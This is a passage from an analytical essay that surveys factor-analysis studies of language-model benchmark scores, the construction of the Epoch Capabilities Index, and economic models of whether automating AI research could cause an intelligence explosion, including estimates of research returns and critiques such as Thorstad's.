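| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 210 |

The correlation between two tests is 1 if their scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Here every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7.

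Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. The analyst first rescales each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1, which gives three tests a total variance of 3. Because every pair of tests has the same correlation, 0.7, the weights are equal, and the first component ranks the models by their total scores. Its variance is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, so it explains 80 per cent of the total variance. The other two components explain 10 per cent each.

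Factor analysis in the strict sense divides each test's variance into a part shared with the other tests and a part unique to that test, and uses factors to explain only the shared part. A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on a factor. In the example, one factor with a loading of about 0.84 on each test reproduces all the correlations, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. This factor explains 70 per cent of the total variance and all of the shared variance. The same scores can therefore give 80, 70 or 100 per cent, so we can't directly compare percentages from studies that use different methods.

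Models A, B and C tie on the first component, although each is best at a different test. Without D and E, every pair of tests would have a correlation of −0.5, and there would be no general factor. Adding D and E, which are better at every test, creates a strong one. Samples of real models have the same problem, because they usually mix old models with new ones.

### The general factor in people

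In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explains this. A general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in human test scores, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

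The pattern is well established, but psychologists disagree about its cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a real capacity that produces it. According to several theories, the first exists without the second. In one of them, each test draws on many small mental processes, and tests correlate because they share some of these processes. If two tests each depend on 100 independent and equally important processes and share 50 of them, their correlation is 0.5, even if no process is used in every test.

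According to another theory, mutualism, abilities help one another develop. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier. Similarly, in the earlier example, coding and experiment planning each raise the other. If a researcher tested systems from different rounds, the two skills would be strongly correlated, and the researcher would find a general factor even though the systems had only two separate skills.

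### One factor or three?

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together the factors explained 82 per cent of the variance, and none explained more than 33 per cent. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small and that the statistical model fitted poorly.

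Ilić and Gignac found one dominant general factor. They collected scores for 3,862 models, removed models that seemed too similar to others, and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

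The *ADELE technical blog* treats these results as conflicting, and attributes the conflict partly to tests that cover too few of the relevant abilities. But the results are more compatible than they look, because three correlated factors can exist beneath a general one. The 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' study had an average correlation of 0.56, which guarantees that the first principal component explains at least 57 per cent of the variance. Their method divides this common variation among factors that match recognisable groups of tasks, and it allows those factors to correlate, as they did.

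The number of factors also depends on the rule for choosing it. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks, partly because they wanted enough to explain 85 per cent of the variance. Under that requirement, even the five-model example would need two components. They don't claim that eight is the correct number. More usefully, they found that two models can have quite different skills despite almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

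Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the general factor is stronger in language models than in people. Models don't get tired or have bad days, so their scores are more reliable. Many of the tests are also very long, and the average correlation among the six shortest was only 0.63. The 12 tests cover a narrower range than a full human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability.

### Newer studies and different tests

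Most analyses from 2026 also find one dominant factor when they use general-purpose benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component explained 79.4 per cent in a sample of frontier models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the figure at almost 70 per cent, though as many as three components were larger than random data would usually produce. These results rule out the idea that each benchmark measures a separate and unrelated ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption behind many leaderboards.

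The factor is weaker on some other kinds of test. *Messier* (2026) compares 55 models on five groups of AI agent tasks: programming, research and reasoning, business workflows, graphical interfaces and function calling. The first component explains 54.8 per cent of the variance, and it takes three components to explain 80 per cent.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 47 per cent of the variance in 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks, but fits the data poorly. A factor for strictness in refusing requests is almost uncorrelated with a factor for truthfulness. So a model's general ability may be a poor predictor of how it behaves.

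The highest figure comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), where the first component explains 95 per cent of the variance. But the study covers only ten models, and all 23 tasks are about cybersecurity. A factor can explain nearly all the variance on such a narrow set of tests without being very general.

There may also be broad factors other than the general one. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor explains 81.5 per cent of the variance in creativity scores across 83 models and six domains. After the researchers removed the variance predicted by a measure of fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), one factor still explained 76.8 per cent of what remained. The creativity tests seem to share something beyond fluid reasoning, although that might be a common cause such as the models' size or age.

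Results also differ on how closely mathematics is tied to the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, one of the mathematics tests had the highest loading on the general factor. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that most academic subjects cluster around a general ability, but that college mathematics and physics are among the clearest exceptions.

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that these analyses miss any ability that no test measures. They also miss any ability on which the models hardly differ. If every current model were equally bad at learning from months of experience on one project, that weakness would not affect the general factor, but it might matter a great deal for AI research.

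### How much is due to age and size?

Differences in release date may make abilities correlate across AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Age has a similar effect in a primary school, where height, reading and arithmetic all correlate strongly because older children are taller and have had more lessons.

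Krakauer tested for a general factor using 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance in scores. After he subtracted from each score the value predicted by a linear trend over release dates, the figure fell to 77 per cent. So some models do better on all the tests than others of about the same age.

Model size also explains part of the pattern. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 groups of difficult language and reasoning tasks. Controlling for each model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) reduced the average correlation between the groups from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation is moderate, but this analysis doesn't control for the amount of computation and data used in training, which can differ a lot between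 models of the same size.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in his data, which accounts for 72 per cent of the shared variance, is largely a stand-in for the AI systems' size. When he included size in the statistical model and stretched out score differences near the top and bottom of each test, the factor split into two large ones, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent. But stretching the scores without including size produced nearly the same split, so the change of scale seems to be responsible. In *One Capability or Many?*, a similar change of scale made the first component larger, so we shouldn't expect it to split the factor in every sample.

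Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened since developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. The 64 per cent figure comes from only four models, and he calls the results provisional. The factor's 79.4 per cent share in the more recent frontier sample gives some reason to doubt that it is disappearing.

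His evidence of trade-offs between abilities is weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the component weights all five tests almost equally, so removing it makes each model's leftover scores add up to about zero. The average correlation then has to be around −0.25, whether or not there are real trade-offs. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with coding.

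### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score fitted to its results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α says how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. For two benchmarks with a slope of 2, the equation gives:

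| Capability | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 88% |

Going from 2 to 3 hardly changes the score on the easy benchmark but adds 38 points on the hard one. This is why a single benchmark can't track progress for long.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores close to the real ones. Because some models have scores on both easy and hard benchmarks, the program can compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks.

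The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, about 1.66 times as much. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged but lowers the ratio to 1.09. Ratios on this scale are therefore meaningless, and the index can't serve as Chalmers's G, because his definition of strict tracking compares ratios.

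Differences are more meaningful because they have a fixed relationship to the odds of success. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the index resembles an Elo rating. Ho and colleagues find that the best models have improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, and that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well. By their formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6. As with chess programs, the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that such measures may only rank systems, which isn't enough to support claims about acceleration.

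### What one number misses

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but they use one because it is simple and works quite well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on this number account for 81 per cent of the variation on average. The errors show some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. Some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern.

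The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, the same questions would count about twice as much. In the five-model example, adding a second reading test with the same scores would give reading more than twice the weight of coding. Model A would then rank above C, and C above B, although the three tied before. A general factor provides weights for claim 1, but they depend on which tests people happened to write.

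Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to newer benchmarks from the index to see what remains after the general factor. The first component explains about half the variance and has positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second is only slightly larger than chance would produce. It has high weights on tests of working as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on some tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The author calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

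The author then describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

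As the author says, Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. But this spending is also compatible with the deep world if training on specialised data improves other abilities.

Claim 3 is true in the deep world and false in the contingent one. Progress could be broad and fast in either world, as long as developers keep funding it. But in the contingent world, an AI system trying to improve all its abilities would have to work on each one separately, and might need new training data each time.

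### From a factor to a lever

A general factor across models doesn't show that anyone can raise all the abilities of one model at once. Suppose a developer trains model A on programming and only its coding score rises, from 30 to 60. Its total rises from 120 to 150, so it moves ahead of B and C on the first component. A higher ECI score could also come from improvement in only a few areas.

In Burnell and colleagues' results, larger models tended to score higher on all three factors. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling. These are correlations, so other differences between the models might explain them. If larger size is what raises all three scores together, an AI system with a fixed amount of hardware would still have to find better algorithms or data with an equally broad effect.

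*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, offers one way to look for such algorithms. It measures capability by the first few principal components of benchmark scores and relates these to training computation within one family of models. One can then express another model's capability as the training computation that family would need to match it. If the other model used much less, its developers probably had better algorithms or data. Comparing its separate abilities in the same way could show whether the improvement was broad or narrow.

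An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could make several copies of a model, train each on a different skill with the same amount of computation, and test every copy on all the skills. Each copy would improve at everything in the deep world, but mainly at the skill it had practised in the contingent world. A later section discusses training experiments on transfer, which test parts of this. Researchers could also train models with an old algorithm and a new one, using the same hardware and data, and see which abilities improve with the new algorithm.

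AI research is the ability that matters most for self-amplification, but most of the benchmarks above measure coding, mathematics or knowledge. Researchers would need to give many models realistic research tasks, such as finding a more efficient way to train a small model, and calculate how strongly success depends on the general factor (the loading). They should compare models of similar age and training computation, since the newest models might otherwise look better at research only because they are better at everything. The factor would explain 25 per cent of the variance in research ability if the loading were 0.5, and 81 per cent if it were 0.9.

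Even a high loading would not establish claim 4, that the level of the quantity determines how fast it increases. Testing this claim requires giving models with different general scores the same computing budget and measuring how quickly they improve AI algorithms. If higher-scoring models make faster progress, the general factor could be part of a feedback loop. Forecasters who use the ECI to calibrate such a loop have to assume some relationship between a model's score and the speed of its progress.

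Even if the general factor is weak, AI systems that are good at AI research could still build systems that are better at it, and the index would then be the wrong measure to track.

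## The argument restated as automated AI research

AI laboratories divide their research into many jobs, with different groups inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, and looking for better network designs or chips. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that automating these jobs one by one could cause an intelligence explosion without any machine that is good at everything. He describes the tasks as "loosely coupled" and says that "none requires universal competence".

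He argues that if advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up any task that people do, then they make it possible to automate and speed up the tasks in AI research. Faster research then brings further advances. This argument doesn't require a number for intelligence, or even a single system that gets better.

By 2017, researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and better ways of adjusting a network during training. Those programs did nothing else, and people still had to define what they searched through. Drexler expected such programs to depend on human insight for some time, but he thought that automating even fairly narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas.

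Drexler calls each automated job a "service". One of the services is developing new services, which is how a collection of specialists could come to cover everything. For example, someone who wants a superhuman chemistry system can have the development services build one. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) says that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". A large set of programs replaces the single superhuman designer in Good's argument.

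Drexler also distinguishes two things that people call intelligence. A child seems intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert because of what he can already do. The two are hard to separate in people, but AI developers separate them routinely. For example, a training algorithm can produce a translation system that learns nothing more after its release. A better training algorithm could improve every future system without changing any existing one. The shared stock of algorithms and tools would improve without any machine having to redesign itself.

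Drexler thinks the usual picture of a self-improving agent has made people complacent, because they assume an intelligence explosion can't happen until someone builds one. He cites the essays by Chollet and Kelly as examples. Chollet's point that civilisation, not an individual, builds AI fits Drexler's view fairly well, but Drexler adds that machines could take over the jobs civilisation has divided up.

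He doesn't offer an argument about returns. He says that the pace of automated development has "no obvious limit", but his model makes no assumption about how fast automation proceeds or how much each advance helps with the next. A fully automated research process could still slow down if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find.

### A weaker conclusion

Drexler narrows what has to improve. One can also weaken the argument's conclusion. Thorstad criticises the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a ratio, so that wording requires a cardinal scale for intelligence.

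A weaker version of the hypothesis is only that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. It does not require claim 1, that one scale ranks all systems, or that AI reach any particular distance above the human level. It could also hold if growth soon ran out, as long as enough progress came first. It may worry someone concerned with safety almost as much as the strong version, because laboratories and governments could have trouble keeping up with a few years' progress in one year, even if the resulting machines were not a thousand times more intelligent than any human.

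*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, takes roughly this position. It says the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, which is a weak version in this sense. In the mechanism they describe, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

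Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the workforce might be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. They allow for a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be wrong.

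### Deriving the condition for acceleration

Most models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new algorithm does the same job with half the computation, A doubles. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

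The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29 per cent.

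So far A has no effect on L. Once AI systems do all the research, it does. If an AI researcher needs half as much computation as before, the same computers can run twice as many of them. With C for the computing power that a laboratory devotes to research:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation dI/dt = k I^p with A in place of intelligence, k = δ C^λ, and p = 1 + λ − β. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec took the same approach long ago, in models where AI labour helps computer hardware improve faster.

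Progress accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Economists usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If research effort has been growing steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. The ratio has this meaning even when people do all the work, so researchers can try to estimate it from the past.

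Suppose that after full automation the first doubling of A takes 12 months, and that β is 0.5. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer.

| Doubling | Months, r = 1.2 | Total months, r = 1.2 | Months, r = 0.8 | Total months, r = 0.8 |
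|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 23.2 | 12.9 | 24.9 |
| 5th | 9.1 | 52.5 | 15.8 | 69.3 |
| 10th | 6.4 | 89.6 | 22.4 | 167.2 |
| 20th | 3.2 | 134.4 | 44.8 | 501.6 |

If r is 1.2, A passes every finite level in just under 15 years, whereas if r is 0.8, A remains finite at all times. The two cases look much alike for the first few years.

Feedback helps a great deal even when r is below 1. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, and they take 14 years with r at 0.8. If the number of researchers had stayed constant after the first year, the same ten doublings would have taken about 75 years. (Human research teams also grow, so this isn't a forecast of progress without automation.)

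### A loop with several owners

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives essentially the same condition in a different way. A small extra improvement in research capability raises the productivity of later research, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Burtsev's "reproduction number" is the first effect divided by the second, and small improvements amplify themselves if it is above 1. For the equation above, the reproduction number is λ/β, the same as r.

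In Burtsev's model, people can remain part of the research process. The important factor is how much of a potential gain is left after checking, training and deployment. A laboratory with fast human reviewers may lose less of that gain than a fully automated one whose results keep failing their tests.

The loop may also run through several organisations. Suppose that each unit of improvement at one laboratory leads to a further 0.7 units there and, through published papers and shared tools, to 0.4 units at a rival. If the rival's improvements have the same effects, each unit leads to 1.1 further units across the two laboratories, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone at 0.7. Drexler made a similar point when he said that recursive improvement could belong to a whole research system and not to any agent in it.

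### What the evidence says about r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, brought much of this evidence together. They argued that once AI systems can do all AI research, the feedback looks strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. They also thought that AI developers might find ways around slow training runs and expensive experiments.

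Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates that Ho and Whitfill published later in 2025. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research labour with the improvement it produced in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

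The measure of labour is crude, because it counts the different people who published papers in a subfield. If efficiency doubled 1.4 times while the number of these people doubled once, the estimate of r would be 1.4. But if work in neighbouring fields also contributed, and the true amount of labour doubled twice, r would be only 0.7. The estimate can also be too low, if the count includes many people whose work didn't help.

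Chan and colleagues list several other reasons why the true value could differ:

- Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from larger computers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of computation for training and fairly small ones when there isn't.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, such as better use of tools. Including them would raise r.
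- Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

The bias from growth in computing power seems to me the most serious of these for a model that holds computing power constant, because it pushes r toward values that make an explosion look likely.

### How fast, if r is above 1

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and find that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

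A λ of 1.40 is odd, however. In Jones's equation λ is supposed to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. Perhaps the author counts understate the growth in labour, or rising computing power has inflated the figure.

With the ratio still at 1.40 to 1.01, the year and a half becomes almost two years if λ is 1 and about three years if λ is 0.6. All three would be dramatic, but they leave rather different amounts of time to react.

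*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extends the simple equation with a sudden speed-up when full automation arrives and a ceiling on how good software can get. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero.

To set the starting point, they imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster. In their simple economic model, this 900-fold increase in thinking speeds up progress by a factor of only about 15 (2.8 from the extra copies times 5.5 from the extra speed). Copies help less than speed because they can duplicate each other's work, and neither speeds up progress proportionally because experiments also need computing power. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. They settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker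 AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

Their median for r is 1.2, the same as in the worked example. They begin with an estimate by Epoch AI for computer vision and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Count the more capable models that efficient training allows | 2.8 |
| Include improvements after the main phase of training | 4 |
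| Allow for no growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Allow for no move to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Let returns worsen as software nears its ceiling | 1.2 |

The adjustment in the second row doubles r, and its size depends on how much gains in capability help research. Davidson and Houlden measure software by the number of AI researchers of a given ability that a company could run on the same computers. When a system becomes more capable instead of needing less compute to run, they ask how many extra copies would have helped research equally. Small machine learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency helps research as much as about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. If they used 1, the same chain of adjustments would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down from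 the start.

Davidson and Houlden allow for a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around their median and run the model many times with different values. In about 60 per cent of runs, more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and in about 20 per cent more than ten years do. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, counting both software and computing power. Since they attribute half of that pace to software, three years of progress means six years' worth of software improvement. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

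Most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. Software had been doubling every three months. With their medians and a ceiling 40 doublings away, which is within their range, the speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. Later doublings get shorter by only about 13 per cent in total, then get longer because r drops below 1 after the seventh. The first year contains almost 25 doublings, or about three years of AI progress.

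If the pace had stayed at its initial level, there would have been 32 doublings. The later changes in pace reduce the year's total by about seven, because the slowdown removes far more doublings than the brief acceleration adds. So in this case the explosion, if that is the right word, comes from the jump in research labour at the start. Most of it would remain even if a sceptic showed that r started at 1 instead of 1.2. But the feedback matters a great deal for the larger outcomes. Getting ten years of progress into one requires returns to stay high until software is close to a distant ceiling.

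### Is this an intelligence explosion?

Ord points out that the equation doesn't describe a rise in intelligence. If A measures efficiency, an increase in A means that the same work takes less computation. He suggests calling the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", because a laboratory can run a growing number of AI researchers, each of which could be exactly as clever as the first.

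The model is tractable largely because it requires only an estimate of how much better research gets when there are more researchers, and economists have at least some evidence about that. It doesn't require an estimate of how much better research gets when the researchers become more intelligent, which Bostrom and the modeller who counted doublings disagreed about.

With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 63 times as fast. The real speedup may be smaller. Chan and colleagues remark that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Copies of one system may also share the same blind spots, while a human laboratory gets some of its best ideas from people who disagree. On the other hand, a company can keep copying its best AI researcher, whereas it would eventually run out of excellent people to hire.

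Ord regards the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, because at any point the AI workforce could also try to make its successors more intelligent, and it would presumably do so whenever that was the better use of its time. This seems right, provided that the workforce can do all the research. But as Ord says, nobody has modelled the rise in intelligence itself.

Chan and colleagues try to cover both cases. When an improvement reduces the computing power needed to run AI researchers, L rises in proportion to A as a matter of arithmetic. When it makes training more efficient, a company gets a more capable system from the same computers, and they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they admit is questionable. The existing estimates of r use training efficiency, so they apply most directly to this second case.

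Davidson and Houlden illustrate the possible combined result using guesses by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of AI progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts into 30 million, each thinking four times faster than before. Each would also be more capable by nearly three times the gap between a median expert and a top one.

That last figure raises the earlier difficulty again. Greenblatt measures ability by rank, so moving from the thousandth best person in a field to the best is a thousandfold improvement, and he assumes that further progress can continue on the same scale. But ranks stop at first place. Beyond it, the number describes how much larger an imaginary profession would have to be for its best member to reach that ability, and there are other ways to continue the scale.

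The number of copies and their speed don't have this problem. Even if we distrust every measure of superhuman ability and drop the last figure, the workforce is still a thousand times larger and four times faster.

### A quantity that raises itself

The argument still relies on a self-raising quantity when it is restated as automated research. Efficiency, A, is a single number, and once L equals C times A, its level affects how fast it rises. But efficiency has units. If an algorithm reaches the same score on the same test with a tenth of the computation, anyone who counts the operations will agree that it is ten times as efficient. Ratios on the Epoch Capabilities Index are meaningless, so efficiency is a much better candidate for Chalmers's self-amplifying G.

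The agreement lasts only as long as everyone uses the same test. Suppose a new algorithm needs a quarter as much computation as the old one for coding and half as much for planning experiments. Its efficiency has risen fourfold at coding and twofold at planning, and combining these into one figure requires weights. Burtsev defines his variable as a weighted average of this kind. He takes a fixed set of research tasks, finds the lowest cost of doing each one to a given standard, and averages the logarithms of the cost reductions. In the example, this gives an overall factor of 2.8 with equal weights, or 3.4 if coding counts three times as much as planning. He says the result is not a universal measure of intelligence.

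As in the example with two skills, the weights can come from the purpose, so each task should count in proportion to how much getting better at it speeds up AI research. In principle, a laboratory could find these weights by experiment. They would change over time, because a task that takes up half of research time today may take up very little once machines can do it quickly.

Tasks that no earlier system could do at any price are harder to include, because their cost falls from infinity to something finite, and no weight turns that into a sensible ratio. Chan and colleagues call it frustrating that nobody knows how A should trade off new capabilities against lower costs. Davidson and Houlden put both on one scale by asking how many extra copies of the old systems would have been equally useful, but there may be no such number for an insight that the old systems would never have had.

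Critics such as Davis and Kelly were therefore right that a growth equation needs one number. Their objection is weaker when that number is the cost of doing AI research to a fixed standard, because a laboratory can measure that cost without deciding what intelligence is. The remaining objection is about returns, since r could turn out to be below 1.

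## Bottlenecks, and what happens when progress needs several abilities at once

Doubts about returns make up most of Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis. He objects that growth would have to stay very fast for a very long time. He takes the growing quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents. Many critics attack that concept, but he grants it for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that machines could come close to the human level. He also notes that someone might restate the argument without general intelligence, as Chalmers did.

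Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model extended the trend to infinity in 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

He expects AI progress to slow down too, because good ideas get harder to find, growth runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and better hardware has brought only modest gains in performance. Most of these reasons apply to automated research as much as to intelligence, so replacing "intelligence" with research efficiency doesn't answer his argument.

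### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish in shallow water are easy to catch, and later catches take longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He argues that machines would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it. He concedes that part of the decline comes from how much researchers have to know, and that machines would cope with that better.

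But harder ideas slow progress only if the difficulty grows faster than the research effort, which happens when r is below 1. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.8 times as much work as the last but also doubles the work AI researchers do in a day, each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the one before.

One of Thorstad's own examples fits this pattern. Under Moore's law, hardware capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold over the same period, and the industry kept the trend going by spending far more on research. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, compared with 21 for capacity, so on these figures r was about 5. If computers could have done all the research, and the research had needed nothing else, progress would have accelerated even as ideas got much harder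 to find.

Chip research also needs things such as laboratories, factories and very expensive equipment. So the example supports Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks more than it supports his argument about ideas.

### Physical limits and modest returns

Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are about ten times as wide as an atom, that circuits overheat if they use too much energy, and that new chip factories cost billions. These limits matter less for a software intelligence explosion, which already assumes fixed hardware. Software has limits too. Ord suggests that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what a different kind of algorithm could do with the same computing power, and that training data may lack information that some skills require. Such limits make it likely that growth ends somewhere, but we can't infer from them whether it ends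 after a twofold or a millionfold improvement.

The argument about modest returns concerns how much performance improves with computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. Thorstad adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

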